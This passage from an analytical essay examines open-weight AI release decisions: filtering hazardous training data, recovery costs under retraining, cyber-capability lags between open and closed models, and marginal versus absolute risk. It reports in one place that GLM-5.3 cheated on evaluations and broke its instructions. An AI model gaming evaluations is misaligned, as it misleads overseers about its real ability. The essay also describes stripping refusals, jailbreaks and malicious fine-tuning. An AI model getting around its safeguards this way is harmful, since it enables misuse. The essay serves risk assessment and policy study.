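If computing costs $50, the remaining protection has to come from the difficulty of getting the data and the skill needed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main bottleneck. They used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose creators spent more than $200,000 on their data sets and tests. That figure includes writing the test questions, so it overstates the price of the text alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good training set might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They add that hazardous material could be much harder to assemble than their harmless substitute, and that nobody knows how good the data must be for the training to work.

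How much protection filtering gives depends on where else the removed knowledge can be found. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Much of what a text filter removes was also on the public web, though an attacker would still have to recognise the useful parts, which is difficult for a novice but not for a specialist. The hardest knowledge to obtain, such as what experienced researchers know but never publish, was probably never in the training data, so a filter can't remove it.

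Scarcity also protects only until one group does the work and publishes the retrained weights.

When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some families of viruses out of the training data, the models got worse mostly on those families and didn't readily make up for the loss from what they knew about others. Restricting access to the most dangerous biological data might therefore work better than filtering data that anyone can download. But the restrictions would have to start before the data spread, and they would also hinder researchers who need the data.

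### Looking the answer up

Web search can give a model the facts that filtering removed from its training data, without any retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training.

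Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely stopped the models from using the abstracts. It also worked well with filtering in several other tests. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find the answer, the model adds little, because a person could use the search tool directly. This is right for a single fact on one page, but it is less convincing when someone needs to combine many papers they can't understand, since a model that reads well could save them much of the work.

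Search would probably undo a filter less completely than this test suggests. Each abstract contained the answer, whereas a real user has to find the right page, and a model trained without a subject may search for the wrong things. A filtered model with a browser would probably gain most where the answers are online, as gpt-oss did, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test one.

### Does the cost keep rising with size?

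Three studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is wider when the models are larger. Maiwald and colleagues found this for proteins, and Rathi and Radford found it for medical text in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute, and that fraction fell to less than 1/7,000 when they instead removed individual medical words and phrases.

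In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap widened with model size, up to 5 billion parameters, on data that included virology and cybersecurity. This is some of the only evidence on cyber, and it covers how well models predict text, not whether they can break into computer systems. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small share of documents. Hacking also relies on general programming skill and persistence, which developers want their models to have, so filtering would probably be less effective against it.

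A wider gap does not necessarily take more data to close. In C = 6PD, the cost rises with P even if D stays the same, so the question is whether larger models also need more tokens. The evidence conflicts:

- In the protein study, recovery took roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many tokens at 650 million parameters as at 150 million. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the cost rose by a factor of 3 to 6, but each token also cost 4.1 times as much to process. The number of tokens may not have risen at all.
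- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found no increase. Their filtered models caught up on medical text after about 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1 billion. By the arithmetic above, the larger model needed about two seconds on an H100.

Glarou and Jaggi's figures are so low partly because their models only had to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and small models know little medicine. Some of the quick recovery may also have come from learning the style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which periodically trains the model against medical text during pretraining, raised the requirement at 1 billion parameters to 2.09 million tokens. That was 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still less than a minute of training on one chip.

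Whether recovery takes more tokens in a larger model matters a great deal for the largest open models. Suppose a developer filtered the training data for a model that used a trillion parameters for every token. Recovery would cost about $6,000 if it still took 305 million tokens, but almost $900,000 if the number of tokens rose in proportion to the model's size. The higher figure is close to the budget of the adversary in OpenAI's study. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would lower both figures. No published experiment comes near that size, so a developer can't yet count on the higher cost.

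## What later open-weight models mean for release decisions

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025: the model stayed below the High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and it added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small but warned that their measurements were noisy.

For gpt-oss, both grounds have held up fairly well. OpenAI's tests of the modified model are still the best available, and attackers now have little reason to prefer it because stronger open models have come out. But the evidence for the second ground was incomplete, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since published scores that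 partly supply the missing comparison. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit real flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0, so gpt-oss may have slightly advanced what open models can do in cybersecurity too.

It would be much harder to defend the release of a leading open model on these grounds in late 2026, at least in cybersecurity.

### How far open models trail closed ones

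Evaluators often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that performed about as well. In July 2026, AISI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. In its earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months.

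The shorter lags come from 70 short tasks, on which each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longest lag comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar weakness. The model was technically strong on short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, often completing the early stages and then failing to build on them.

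Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. The difference was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help on tasks that V4-Pro solves occasionally, but not on tasks it can't solve at all.

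#### CAISI's scale

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using the same scale for both. In the units of its charts, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

A model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving any task. For example, a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Ten times that is 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. The same gain would raise a 50% chance to 91%, and a 1% chance to only 9%.

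CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4-Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve 78% of the tasks that V4-Pro has a 20% chance of solving. CAISI judged V4-Pro to be about 8 months behind, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about 2 months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

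CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber. It therefore lagged by about 6 months overall and 4 months in cyber, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

#### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model that Moonshot AI released in July. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It earns partial credit for lesser results, such as reproducing a crash.

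| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure is from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, all from partial credit. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the outcome that matters most. It did finish The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The better closed models finished in 6 or 7 of ten runs.

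Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps with the same token budget, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this range. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes a clear improvement on long attacks. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored 0% on those scenarios.

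#### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two more open models followed within four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index to place Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Those defences included real-time antivirus and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished one range in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither model finished Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

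The lag may be shorter outside cyber. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general capability index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Open model | Tester and test | Lag |
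|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new cyber ranges | about 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | 64 days at release |

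These figures show no clear trend. AISI's July estimate of the lag was shorter than its estimate for 2025, but the July estimate covered only two models, and in December AISI said the gap had "broadly held". The measured lag also varies by several months depending on the test. The open-weight GLM 5.1 even beat Opus 4.6 on one security tester's private set of ten hacking scenarios, described in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*.

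A steady lag still means that open models are getting more dangerous as quickly as closed ones, only later.

### What the lags leave out

AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models it tested, and it says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. Even a small adjustment can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which does little more than specify the answer format, and scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without it. However, increasing the token budget to 50 million did not change AISI's comparison on short tasks, where each open model still matched the same closed model.

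CAISI's scale can be used to convert gains from elicitation roughly into months. If V4-Pro was 460 points and 8 months behind closed models, those models had been gaining about 58 points a month. Doubling the odds of success adds 120 points, or about two months of progress. An attacker who used a better scaffold to raise an open model's success rate from 33% to 50% would therefore bring it about two months closer to the closed models as CAISI tested them. A good scaffold might help the closed models just as much, which would leave the lag unchanged, but the attacker would still have the more capable system about two months sooner than the published lag suggests.

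Further training could make a much bigger difference. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). As part of this training, the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could do this too (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

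Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar history. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 struggled to finish an undefended cyber range in July, but the retrained version was finishing a defended one by the end of the year.

OpenAI's extra training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's cyber performance, but it used only 264 puzzles. Z.ai and Moonshot made large gains by retraining models whose weights were already public or soon would be. Their gains show that a model can have a lot of room for improvement when its developer first releases it. In the condition E + m ≥ A(T), the allowance for what outsiders add after testing, m, can therefore be large within a few months. The gains don't show what a criminal group could achieve, because both companies can build a model from scratch and have far more resources than the adversary OpenAI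 imagined.

#### Missing tests after retraining

The obvious way to measure this headroom is to retrain the model before release, as OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues consider a worst-case test of this kind essential before a developer releases any weights. Comparable public tests of leading open models from 2026 are hard to find. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact, and neither AISI nor Irregular describes retraining a model before testing it. The nearest case is Kimi K2.5. Independent evaluators removed most of its refusals for under $500, but they didn't try to make it more skilled.

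Such a test would be especially useful for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. That is a serious attempt to limit misuse, and unusual for a model launch. But outsiders can retrain the model, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, most protections added after pretraining failed within a few hundred training steps. The reduced score is for the model as released, so a developer that relies on it needs to know how much retraining it would take to restore the original ability.

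High scores also need checking because a model that cheats may be less skilled than its score implies, though an attacker wouldn't mind if it broke rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but violate its instructions in separate evaluations.

### Would a leading open model still be below High?

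In 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High because it scored below o3, which was also below High. Scoring below OpenAI's newer models no longer shows that a model is below High, because OpenAI has treated GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. A developer can now release a model that trails the best closed models by half a year and is still dangerous by OpenAI's standards.

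GLM-5.3 may already be such a model. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. Matching a High model on one benchmark does not make GLM-5.3 High, and outsiders can't determine whether it is because OpenAI keeps its thresholds private, as METR complained. But nobody could use OpenAI's 2025 argument to clear GLM-5.3 in cyber.

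Some evidence from real software supports this. When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build exploits this way for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 per release. These exploits are better evidence of danger than solving a puzzle would be, because they worked on a program that millions of people use. Using one in a successful crime would still take more work, such as getting victims to visit a malicious page.

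#### The gap in biology

Public results on open models in biology are much scarcer. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In the formula S = (1 − r)q, the results therefore provide evidence about r, which an outsider can bring close to zero anyway, but almost none about q.

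The French non-profit SaferAI came closer to measuring skill. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the exploit-building tasks. The two results are compatible, because refusals seem to depend a great deal on how the task is worded.

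General science scores have also risen. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA in CAISI's tests, four points below GPT-5.5, whereas gpt-oss scored 80% at its highest setting in OpenAI's tests. Current open models therefore probably know more biology than gpt-oss did. But GPQA also covers physics and chemistry, and OpenAI's biology study found that a model could answer written questions well and still be poor at working out why an experiment had failed. Nobody has published TroubleshootingBench scores for a leading 2026 open model after removing its refusals, so we don't know whether newer open models still have this weakness.

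The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, and even a model with a high q might not help them much in a laboratory, as the 2025 trial suggested. To use OpenAI's first ground in biology, a developer would have to repeat the measurements.

### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

OpenAI's second ground is marginal risk. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another one denies people its benefits and does little to stop attackers, who can use the existing one. The argument is particularly strong for open weights because nobody can withdraw the older model.

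If each developer compares its new model only with the best existing open model, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that each new open model gains 100 points on CAISI's scale over the previous best, and that the best open model now succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time. The success rate would rise to about 9% after one release, 34% after four and 84% after eight. No single release would add more than about 14 percentage points, which a test with a few dozen tasks could easily fail to detect, so every developer could truthfully say that its model added little.

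Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, the danger a model poses by itself, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually push open models to High or Critical without any clear jump. Open models then went from stalling at step 11 of The Last Ones in June 2026 to matching Mythos 5 on harder ranges by the end of the year. Some of those gains were large, so a careful marginal test might have caught them, but the overall rise is the kind OpenAI had warned about.

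Holding back a model above an absolute threshold achieves much less once someone has already released one. The first release above the threshold does most of the damage, and a developer that looks only at marginal risk is likely to miss that its model is the first to cross if each release adds only a little risk. A sensible policy would use both tests, applying the absolute test most strictly to a developer whose model is about to become the most capable open model and giving the marginal test more weight for the developers behind it.

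#### What counts as already available

A marginal comparison also depends on what the developer includes in the baseline. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss, so gpt-oss appeared to add more than it did. Including closed models makes an open model appear to add less than it does if the developer ignores the closed models' safeguards. For example, SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7, a closed model, because it refused so consistently.

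On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 48% with its outer safeguards switched off and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 39%. If the public version of Opus 4.8 refused 90% of such tasks, an attacker using it would score (1 − 0.9) × 48%, or about 5%, compared with 39% using GLM-5.2. The open model would then be much more useful to the attacker, despite being months behind in skill. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos has similarly argued that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

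The size of this advantage depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with a working jailbreak faces a much lower r until the developer fixes the weakness.

Price and ease of use also belong in the comparison. An open model that only matches an existing one on benchmarks but costs a tenth as much to run would let an attacker try ten times as many targets on the same budget.

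### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't easily provide. AISI lists several:

- Users can run the model privately, without sending data to its developer.
- They can adapt it to their own tasks, and the developer can't change or discontinue it.
- Researchers can study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. AISI does such research itself.

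Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American closed models had refused to help. Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers, since both may need to understand how an exploit works. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers free scans to open-source maintainers.

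Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue could be right about some defenders and Papadatos about others. A large technology company may repair a flaw within hours of finding it, but many smaller organisations install updates late or not at all.

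The strongest argument against alarm is what happened after the release of GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that there was little public evidence of serious harm more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert had concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. Then, in October, came a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Lambert still largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs.

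A month or two without a disaster is modest evidence. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, victims often discover attacks late, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, since defenders using AI to look for flaws would increase the number of disclosures too. Still, some people had predicted chaos if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview, and the first months with GLM-5.3 fell well short of that.

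### The case for limits

People who favour limits on release stress that releasing a dangerous model's weights is a mistake that can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards, but warns that a determined few may do so. It adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

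Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and so has an interest in this comparison. The exact percentage matters little to a capable attacker, who can remove an open model's safeguards altogether. It matters more to people who would use the model without modifying it.

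#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers can delay the release of weights rather than withhold them permanently. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that places few restrictions on users, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

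The two-week delay set a useful precedent but gave defenders little extra time. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and two weeks lengthens a lag of 4 to 7 months by about 7% to 11%. By comparison, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders months to search for flaws before an open model had similar skills, and they found more than 10,000.

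Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the released weights, and users can remove them cheaply. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

A delay would be worth more if the developer used it to find out what the model could do after retraining, and was willing to keep the weights closed if the result was bad. Two weeks is less than the 14 business days (nearly three weeks) that OpenAI allowed for changes to its gpt-oss tests, but a developer that had prepared the data beforehand could still do some of this work in that time.

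Governments have mostly left release decisions to developers. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Open models therefore get less official scrutiny before release than closed ones, even though developers cannot recall an open model once it is released.
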